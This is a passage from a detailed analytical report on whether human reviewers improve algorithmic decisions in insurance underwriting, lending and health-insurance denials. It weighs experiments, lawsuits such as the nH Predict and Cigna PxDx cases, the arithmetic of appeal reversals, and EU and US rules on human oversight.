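|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter alone | $9,500 and $16,700 | +$100 | $3,600 | $3,601 |
| Model alone | $10,000 and $10,000 | −$3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Underwriter moves the model's price by up to 10% | $9,500 and $11,000 | −$2,750 | $750 | $2,850 |
| Underwriter goes halfway from the model's price to their own | $9,750 and $13,350 | −$1,450 | $1,800 | $2,311 |

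In this example, the model is more accurate than the underwriters despite its bias, and combining the two is more accurate than either alone. But if the model's price had been the correct $13,000, any override would have added error, typically $1,300 with the 10% limit and about $1,800 with the halfway rule. The 10% limit therefore works better than the halfway rule when the model is good, but worse when the model is badly biased.

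Averaging several underwriters' quotes reduces noise without a model. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), expected 12 underwriters to eliminate the noise and leave the bias. More exactly, averaging *n* independent quotes divides the noise by √*n*, so four underwriters would halve it and 12 would cut it by about 70%, though few policies are worth that much labor.

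### What insurers have checked

Life insurers use random samples and audits to check how many applicants who skipped the usual medical tests belonged in a worse risk class. They then calculate how many extra deaths to expect as a result. If eight in 100 applicants belong in a class with mortality 150% higher than the class they got, the group will have about 12% more deaths than the insurer priced for, which matches the lower of the Society of Actuaries' two estimates.

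Those checks did not compare humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI on the same applications. MassMutual's simulation and Roy and Singh's underwriting test didn't either.

An insurer that already runs random checks could make that comparison cheaply. For each sampled applicant, it could record the class chosen by the model, by an underwriter who saw only the same short file, and by another underwriter who also saw the model's answer. It could then score all three against full underwriting. Full underwriting also relies on judgment, so the insurer should have several underwriters do it separately and average their views. Otherwise, noise in the reference answer will hide small differences.

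Suppliers' claims are no substitute for such a test. Roy and Singh repeat industry figures of 99.3% accuracy on standard policies and a 43% improvement in accuracy on complex ones, but don't explain how accuracy was measured. If accuracy started at 60%, a 43% improvement could mean a rise to 86%, or 43% fewer errors, which would raise it only to 77%. Neither figure means much without a reference answer to compare against, and they don't show what an underwriter added.

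Larzelere surveyed 47 casualty underwriters, just over half of whom had worked with predictive models. They said they often used a model's result, rather than overriding it, when they disagreed with it. Most still underwrote as they had before, but a sizable group spent less time on the work because they knew the model's result would prevail. The respondents came from Larzelere's own contacts and most had over 20 years' experience, so the survey can't show how common these reactions are.

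Acceptance rates can be hard to interpret. Larzelere worked for an insurer with rigid rules about its model, where appeals were "essentially futile". An underwriter there might spot an error and still accept the finding. The records would look like automation bias, but training the underwriter to be more skeptical wouldn't help. The insurer would have to change the rules, and should first check whether the underwriters' objections are usually right.

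Accuracy is also hard to measure in fraud detection, because the reviewer's finding is often treated as the correct answer. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and software flags 500 claims, 120 of them fraudulent. Investigators confirm fraud in 100 of those 120 and wrongly find it in 10 of the 380 honest ones. The insurer's records show 110 confirmed frauds. They don't show that 10 of those claims were honest, that investigators cleared 20 fraudulent claims, or that the software missed another 80.

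The insurer could find these errors by mixing randomly chosen unflagged claims into the investigators' work and hiding which claims the software had flagged. A second investigator could judge the same claims independently. Comparing their findings with those of investigators who see the flags would show whether a flag makes investigators more likely to find fraud in an honest claim.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

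Lending offers better experiments than insurance because borrowers make or miss payments every month, whereas serious insurance claims are rare and can take years to arrive. Lenders, like insurers, use models to judge applicants and set terms, and let people overrule some of the results. But lenders may also know their customers in ways that an underwriter reading an application doesn't. Because of these differences, results from lending can suggest what to test in insurance but can't replace those tests.

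Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, within a range that Credit2B set. They were told to use it to apply their expertise and private information. Neither half knew about the experiment.

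The experiment compared more human discretion with less, because the control group did not rely on AI alone. Many companies already allowed some departures from the model's recommendation, so loans in both groups differed from it by about 51% on average before the experiment. The slider increased that gap by about 18 percentage points relative to the control group.

Companies with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments over the next two months. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more overall. The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

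Private information is a plausible reason, since companies departed further from the model when they had recorded comments about the customer. One customer had written, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". A promise like that is weak evidence, but a supplier who has dealt with the customer for years may know whether to believe it.

Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had more late payments than the control group. They may have been accepting risk to win sales, since their orders grew 68% more than the control group's. That effect is surprisingly large for a two-month trial, and some of the order data are customers' projections. If that explanation is right, some of these overrides were mistakes about risk but sensible business decisions. The same could be true when an insurance underwriter cuts a premium to keep a valued client.

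Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the findings for particular groups are less certain than the overall finding. They also counted payments as late when they were only a day overdue, so the trial can't show whether discretion prevented large losses over a longer period.

### Car loans decided by people or by an equation

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports a comparison in which an automated system outperformed human underwriters. A large American car lender randomly assigned about two million applications to one or the other, which resulted in about 140,000 loans. The automated system was simple. According to the paper's online appendix, it put facts about the loan and borrower into a regression equation, while the underwriters used guidelines to place loans in risk tiers.

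| | Automated loans compared with human-underwritten loans |
|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 2.7 percentage points higher (29.1% against 26.4%) |
| Default rate | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Annual interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

About 40% of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit on those loans. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose original terms had ended, the automated loans had a similar advantage, at 2.5 points.

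The profit figure reflects pricing as well as prediction, because the underwriters charged less. The lender competes for loans in auctions, where a lower rate is more likely to win, so profit per loan doesn't show which method earned more in total. The equation's lower default rate is better evidence that it chose or priced loans more accurately.

Some of the underwriters' losses probably came from their incentives. The lender charged higher rates on loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters made unusually many risky loans just below that cutoff, where they could offer a competitive rate. Among loans just below the cutoff, the default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower for those underwritten by machine. Indarte (2021), a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that the lender paid underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay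 based on how their loans performed. Because they were paid per contract, underwriters might have made some loans even when they recognized that the borrower was risky.

Indarte also points out that data on rejected applicants would have helped confirm that the assignment was random, and asks whether algorithms would do worse in small-business lending, where personal knowledge matters more.

### Why the two experiments differ

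The experiments compared different things, so their results are compatible. The car lender compared the equation with underwriters who decided without seeing its answer. The suppliers all had a model, and the experiment tested giving them more freedom to depart from it. A model could outperform an unaided person, and that person's corrections could still improve its results.

The two groups also had different information and incentives. A supplier deals with its customer repeatedly and loses money if the customer doesn't pay. The car underwriters assessed applications that came through dealers and earned something for each contract regardless of its quality.

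The difficult cases were also of different kinds. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex ones. Among the suppliers, people helped most with customers about whom there was little public information. An insurer that refers every complex case to an underwriter could therefore lose accuracy, unless the underwriter knows something about those cases that the model doesn't.

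At a Chinese small-business lender, people decided on loans alone from 2016 to 2020, AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since decided with AI recommendations, according to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Comparing these periods would mix the effect of the method with changes in the economy and the borrowers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead studies what makes officers more useful within the last arrangement. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. A discussant's slides, *AI-assisted Lending*, give examples of soft information from the officers' written comments, including family support and explanations of a lawsuit.

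A lender's instructions can also affect how well its reviewers make decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The experiment compared two ways of using the AI, so it doesn't show whether the officers did better than the AI alone.

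These experiments suggest that the value of an insurance underwriter's overrides depends more on the work the underwriter does than on the job title. A life underwriter who works from the same file the model uses is in much the same position as the car underwriters. A commercial underwriter who has visited the factory and talked to its manager is closer to the position of the suppliers, and is more likely to improve the price by overriding the model.

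## Health insurance denials: what reversals, audits and lawsuits show

Health insurers also make decisions after underwriting, each time a doctor asks them to pay for treatment. Software sorts many of these requests, and physicians sign the denials. There seems to be no trial like Dane County's for these decisions, so most of the evidence comes from appeals, audits and lawsuits.

### From request to appeal

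Suppose an 80-year-old woman has broken her hip, and her hospital doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing and therapy. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, which means that a private insurer provides her coverage under Medicare, the US government's health program for older people. The insurer requires prior authorization, so it has to approve the stay before it will pay. Her request could go through these steps:

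1. The hospital submits the request through an online portal or by fax. Software compares it with the insurer's rules and may approve it at once.
2. A nurse or therapist working for the insurer reads her records and can approve the stay.
3. If the nurse or therapist can't approve it, one of the insurer's physicians decides and signs any denial.
4. She or her doctor can appeal. The insurer first reconsiders its own decision. If it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer that Medicare hires. After that she can try a hearing office, an appeals council and finally a federal judge.

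Once she has moved in, the insurer checks at intervals whether she still needs to be there, and it can stop paying.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report based on documents from three large insurers, notes that insurers consistently say their software may only approve requests and that physicians make every final denial on medical grounds. Some states now require physicians to make these denials. This is the denial-only review described earlier. The software can still lead to denials by influencing which cases reach a physician and when.

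### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for several insurers. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought it in 2020. nH Predict uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function they will regain and how much help they will need afterward.

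In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died brought a class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) alleges that the company treated the tool's estimates as orders and disciplined or fired employees who departed from them. It also alleges that the company typically stopped paying after one to three weeks, although the patients' own doctors thought they needed more care.

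UnitedHealth Group says in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the nurses and therapists, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. It says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company describes the tool as a way to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home in time.

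No court has decided which account is right. Even by the company's account, though, the tool can affect denials. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs the facility, although the company says the coordinators make the final choice. A physician can stop payment only after a coordinator refers the case, so an earlier check allows an earlier denial. Coordinators also filter most of what the physicians see, since naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians.

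Following nH Predict wouldn't necessarily make decisions worse. If it is good at estimating when patients can go home, using it could stop coordinators from keeping them too long. But if the plaintiffs are right that employees could not depart from its estimates, they could not correct the wrong ones, such as an estimate that was too short because the patient later caught an infection.

The lawsuit may never settle whether the denials were wrong. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether it kept that promise. A jury could find that software had replaced physicians and still not consider whether any patient should have stayed longer.

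In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose a wide range of documents. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, these include policies going back to January 2017, performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and physicians, and contact details for those who took part in denying coverage to 300 patients. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge refused requests for the tool's source code and for all employee disciplinary records. The order does not decide whether the allegations are true.

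Filings since then have not changed that. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify the class and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. In August the plaintiffs objected to a new defense (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026), and in September UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

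The records could still help show how much the tool influenced reviewers. An analyst could compare the date coverage ended with the date nH Predict had estimated. Many matches wouldn't prove that reviewers deferred to the tool, because the dates would also match if its estimates were accurate or helped set the dates of the checks. Cases where patients recovered more slowly than estimated would be better evidence. If the company usually stopped paying for these patients on the estimated date anyway, its reviewers were probably following the tool.

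### Why denials rose at UnitedHealthcare

The plaintiffs also cite the Senate report's figures. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). The rate rose to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

These figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth brought its own staff, training and procedures as well as its tool. NaviHealth also started work halfway through 2019, so the 8.7% baseline may already partly reflect its involvement.

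UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model for authorizing requests, and an internal committee's minutes recorded faster reviews and more denials. In April a committee approved separate software that finds evidence for a doctor or nurse to verify, after hearing that it saved six to ten minutes per review. From March 2020 to May 2023, Medicare relaxed some admission rules to relieve crowded hospitals, which may have changed the kinds of patients for whom hospitals requested care.

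In the Senate report, CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same years, so the pandemic alone probably doesn't explain the rise in UnitedHealthcare's rate. But CVS began requiring prior authorization for many more requests, which could have hidden a change in how strictly it judged them.

Humana's denial rate for requests for care in long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for long periods, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The increase followed training sessions that taught reviewers how to assess these requests and explain denials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence showing how much Humana used predictive software to deny requests. An insurer may therefore be able to raise its denial rate substantially just by changing what it tells its reviewers.

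A higher denial rate doesn't necessarily mean less accurate decisions. According to UnitedHealthcare's minutes, the extra denials in its 2021 test came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If that was right, the software was helping reviewers reject requests that should have failed. Someone would have to reassess the patients' files to find out, because wrongful denials would also raise the total.

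### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna's PxDx system is a clear example of human review in name only. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described the system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. It sent mismatches to Cigna's doctors, who could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

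Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews didn't stop anyone from getting care because they took place after treatment, but a denial could still leave a patient with the bill.

When doctors didn't open the files, the denials were exactly as accurate as the matching rule. The rule may have been quite accurate, because checking a diagnosis against a list is simple. Because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the time per claim is better evidence of inattention than a high agreement rate would be.

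In 2025, a federal court in California let part of *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit over PxDx, go ahead. Cigna's policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the court found it plausible that Cigna had broken that promise. This early ruling addressed only whether the plaintiffs had a case to argue, so it doesn't establish how the doctors worked or how many denials were wrong. Riebel and colleagues cite the ruling in the UnitedHealth case.

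### What reversal rates prove

In September 2026, posts circulated online about an AI with a "90% error rate" that UnitedHealth was using to deny care (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The number probably comes from an allegation that the company reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). Even if that is true, it isn't an error rate, because most patients don't appeal.

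Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 80. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 900. If the insurer would have upheld them all, it would have reversed 80 of the 1,000 denials, or 8%. If it would have reversed them all, the total would be 980, or 98%. An 80% reversal rate is consistent with anything in between. In general:

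lowest possible share = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share not appealed

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has published recent figures for 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Its report *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term hospitals and rehabilitation facilities. The denial rates for those two come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, and the appeal rate comes from Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The last column applies the two formulas.

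| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials that would be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | about a third | 43% | 14% to 81% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | about a third | 36% | 12% to 79% |

The ranges for the insurers' skilled nursing denials and the other denials mostly overlap once patients who didn't appeal are included. The skilled nursing denials look far worse when judged by appeal success alone.

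The true share could be anywhere in these ranges, depending on who appeals. Patients and doctors may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would mean that the denials they didn't appeal were more often right. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may have gone home or paid for the care themselves.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The hospital may have sent a missing record with the appeal, so that the denial was reasonable on the original file. An insurer may also pay because fighting the appeal would cost more. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's) reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. Either almost all of those denials were wrong, or the company was approving nearly every claim that was appealed. In the second case, the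 reversals are weak evidence of which denials were wrong.

Insurers can also lower the reversal rate without making better decisions. In December 2022, according to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. If an insurer used such predictions to approve at the start the requests that patients would probably win on appeal, fewer appeals would succeed, but patients who were unlikely to appeal would still face the same wrong denials.

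naviHealth's figures need particular care. It processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the HHS OIG data and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. It would be easy to blame nH Predict, but UnitedHealth Group says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these requests. The company also says naviHealth doesn't use it for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, where naviHealth denied 68% and 73% of requests. If that account is accurate, naviHealth's staff, its rules or some other software produced these denials.

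### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of denials avoids the bias that arises because only some denials are appealed. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general's office randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. Its reviewers, including physicians, found that the insurers should have approved 13% of the requests because they met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, whereas the appeal figures for skilled nursing left a range of 82 points.

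An earlier inspector general report, from 2018, found that insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients appealed. The two reports cover different years and apply different tests, so the gap between 75% and 13% is only approximate, but it suggests that treating appealed denials as typical can be misleading. This mistake is easy to make. For example, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's, describes the 2018 figure as the share of "denied prior authorization requests" overturned on appeal, which could be read as three quarters of all denials.

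The 2022 audit measured the insurers' final decisions but did not separate the physicians' contribution from that of any software. HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. Those records would also need to include the software's findings to show what the physicians contributed.

### Medicare's WISeR program

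Medicare is now testing its own two-stage system, in which private companies use AI to help assess doctors' requests for approval and a clinician must review every denial. The program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors in those states need advance approval for certain procedures in traditional Medicare, such as steroid injections in the spine.

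The best early evidence on what those clinicians add comes from Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. So out of every 100 requests, physicians reviewed about 38, approving 22 and denying 16.

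If the software made the initial findings, the physicians overrode 58% of those they saw, so they were not rubber-stamping them. By the override test, they added accuracy if more than 11 of the 22 approvals were right, but nobody has published an independent check of those approvals. Some may have followed new paperwork from the treating doctor rather than a different reading of the same file. The figures cover only the early period in one state.

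Results were very different in other states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the agency that runs Medicare and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. EFF (2026) reports that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told the agency before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Differences in approval rates between states could therefore reflect unfinished software as much as the judgment of an AI or a clinician.

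The companies also have a financial reason to deny. Medicare pays them a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim, and they lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal. If patients appealed 18% of denials, as they did for skilled nursing, a company would keep its payment for 82% of its denials even if all of its denials were wrong. Medicare also cuts payments to companies with low quality scores, but EFF found that it cuts them by only 5–10%.

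*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that Medicare sent to four of the six companies between January and March, mostly about backlogs, missing decision letters and an online portal that didn't open on time. Medicare told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether the company was following program guidance. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

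In a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress have asked for the number of approvals, denials and appeals in each state. Those figures would show how strict each company is, but the appeal figures would again give only a wide range for the share of denials that were wrong. A random audit like the inspector general's would narrow that range.

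## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Suppose a claims physician is reviewing an AI's recommendation to refuse an operation. A law could require that the physician, not the software, makes the decision, that she is qualified to judge this kind of operation, that she reads the patient's file, and that she is free to decide differently from the AI. It could also require someone to test how often the final decisions are right. Most rules impose some of the first four requirements, but few require testing.

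| Rule | A person decides | Competent reviewer | Individual file | Power to depart | Results tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | In guidance | In guidance | In guidance | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, a person oversees | Yes | Not specified | Yes | The AI's only |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The AI's only |
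| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The AI's only |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether the reviewer's decisions are better than the AI's would have been.

### That a person decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. As Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include consent and decisions necessary for a contract, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*. Under those two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene,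 give their side and contest the decision.

Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered another way around the rule. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that people could otherwise circumvent Article 22, and its observation that low scores led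 to refusal "in almost all cases". A life insurer that buys mortality scores from another company could presumably face the same question.

The SCHUFA test depends on how much the lender relies on the score, which is hard to measure. Dane County's judge often agreed with the PSA without seeing it, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance. The test also doesn't depend on whether the score is accurate. A lender could weaken the link between scores and refusals by overriding more scores at random, which would make its decisions worse.

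The European Commission has proposed moving away from Article 22's general ban on automated decisions and making such decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. A later draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi.

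In the United States, most such rules concern health insurance. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) surveys them as of April 2026. At that time, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to DHInsights. Some allow only a licensed health professional to deny care. Nebraska's law resembles Article 22. As Mondaq describes it, the law bars insurers' reviewers from basing certain coverage decisions "solely" on an AI algorithm. More states have since passed laws, most of which take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in 2028, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

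A New Jersey bill, A5494, would extend the idea to home, car and flood insurance. Santiago (2026), in *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*, reports that it would bar insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The bill had not become law as of September 2026.

### That the reviewer is competent and reads the file

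California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This is stricter than only requiring a physician to sign each denial, which would permit something like Cigna's PxDx system.

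SB 1120 also requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information rather than rely solely on group data. This should make the AI's findings more accurate, but the software and the physician may then be working from much the same file. In that case, the physician would have information the software lacks only if she got it elsewhere, for example by calling the treating doctor.

Other states have similar rules. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make denials based on medical necessity, KFF reports. Georgia's SB 444 takes effect in January 2027. It lets AI take part in decisions but requires a review involving a clinical peer before any denial, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). The software may not override the peer's judgment. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage already require a health professional to review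 denials based on medical necessity, and prohibit decisions by software that doesn't consider individual circumstances.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on the AI's decision without specifying what that means. A physician could therefore sign off after reading only the page the software had highlighted in each file.

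State laws also generally can't regulate employers' self-insured health plans, which KFF says cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. Federal law requires those plans to give claims a "full and fair" review, but no federal guidance explains what that means when AI is involved. Most of the state laws cover only decisions about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because the policy excludes that type of care.

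The federal government may also challenge state laws. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order calling for such challenges in December 2025 and that the Justice Department set up a task force for them the next month. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws by itself.

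### That the reviewer can overrule the AI

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on a reviewer's powers. They apply to "high-risk" systems. The list in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, AI that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law, and some tools that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending.

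Under the oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

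Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, which reduced people's accuracy more than automation bias did in the judgments that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed. Warning reviewers only about automation bias could make under-reliance worse. A reviewer can also be fully aware of automation bias and still be unable to tell which findings are wrong.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes software that reviews life insurance applications as high-risk under the Act, but not software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid. A European insurer using a system like PxDx would therefore probably not have to follow Article 14, though Article 22 could still apply. Software that flags possible fraud in applications for public sickness benefits is high-risk, even though a case handler investigates every flag.

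These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, so an insurer could keep an old pricing model outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

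The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and his sentencing judge received a report with high risk scores from COMPAS. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the maker of COMPAS kept the tool's method secret.

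Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who refers to a score must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stands, though it binds only Wisconsin's courts.

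Requiring independent reasons makes a sentence easier to challenge on appeal, but it doesn't show what the judge would have done without the score. The judge in Loomis said the sentence would have been the same. A judge could believe this and still have been anchored by the score, and there was no record of what the judge thought before seeing it.

### That someone tests the results

California is one of the few states that require insurers to check how well the software works. SB 1120 requires them to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically and revise it to maximize accuracy and reliability. KFF reports that the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect automated systems for reviewing care at any time, though this doesn't guarantee that the systems will be tested.

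The NAIC's model bulletin, adopted in 2023, applies to all types of insurance that states regulate. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. It sets an expectation that decisions made or supported by AI comply with existing insurance law, and directs insurers to adopt written policies and controls. Regulators can ask for the results of validation, testing and audits. When insurers decide how strict their controls should be, they may consider how much people are involved in the final decision. This would be reasonable if the people were known to catch errors, but the bulletin doesn't direct insurers to show that they do.

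The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but doesn't set an accuracy requirement for the decisions people make with them. Article 26 requires organizations to monitor their systems and keep the automatic logs, generally for at least six months. Those logs could show what the AI recommended, but Article 26 doesn't require a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation.

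Even if a law required final decisions to be accurate, complying with it would not show whether the reviewer helped unless the law also required comparing those decisions with the AI's results alone.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who carried out the experiment on predictions about defendants with Chen, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument concerns government, but most of it also applies to insurers. It has five steps:

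1. Many policies let agencies use algorithms for important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognize and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves flaws in the algorithm uncorrected while making it seem safe to use.
5. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

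Green concludes that human oversight should not be the main safeguard.

The third step is true of many reviewers, but not all. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their formula would have, but Dane County's judge did better than the PSA on new violent arrests, and suppliers who could adjust credit limits had fewer late payments. These results undermine laws that assume review works, but they don't show that it always fails.

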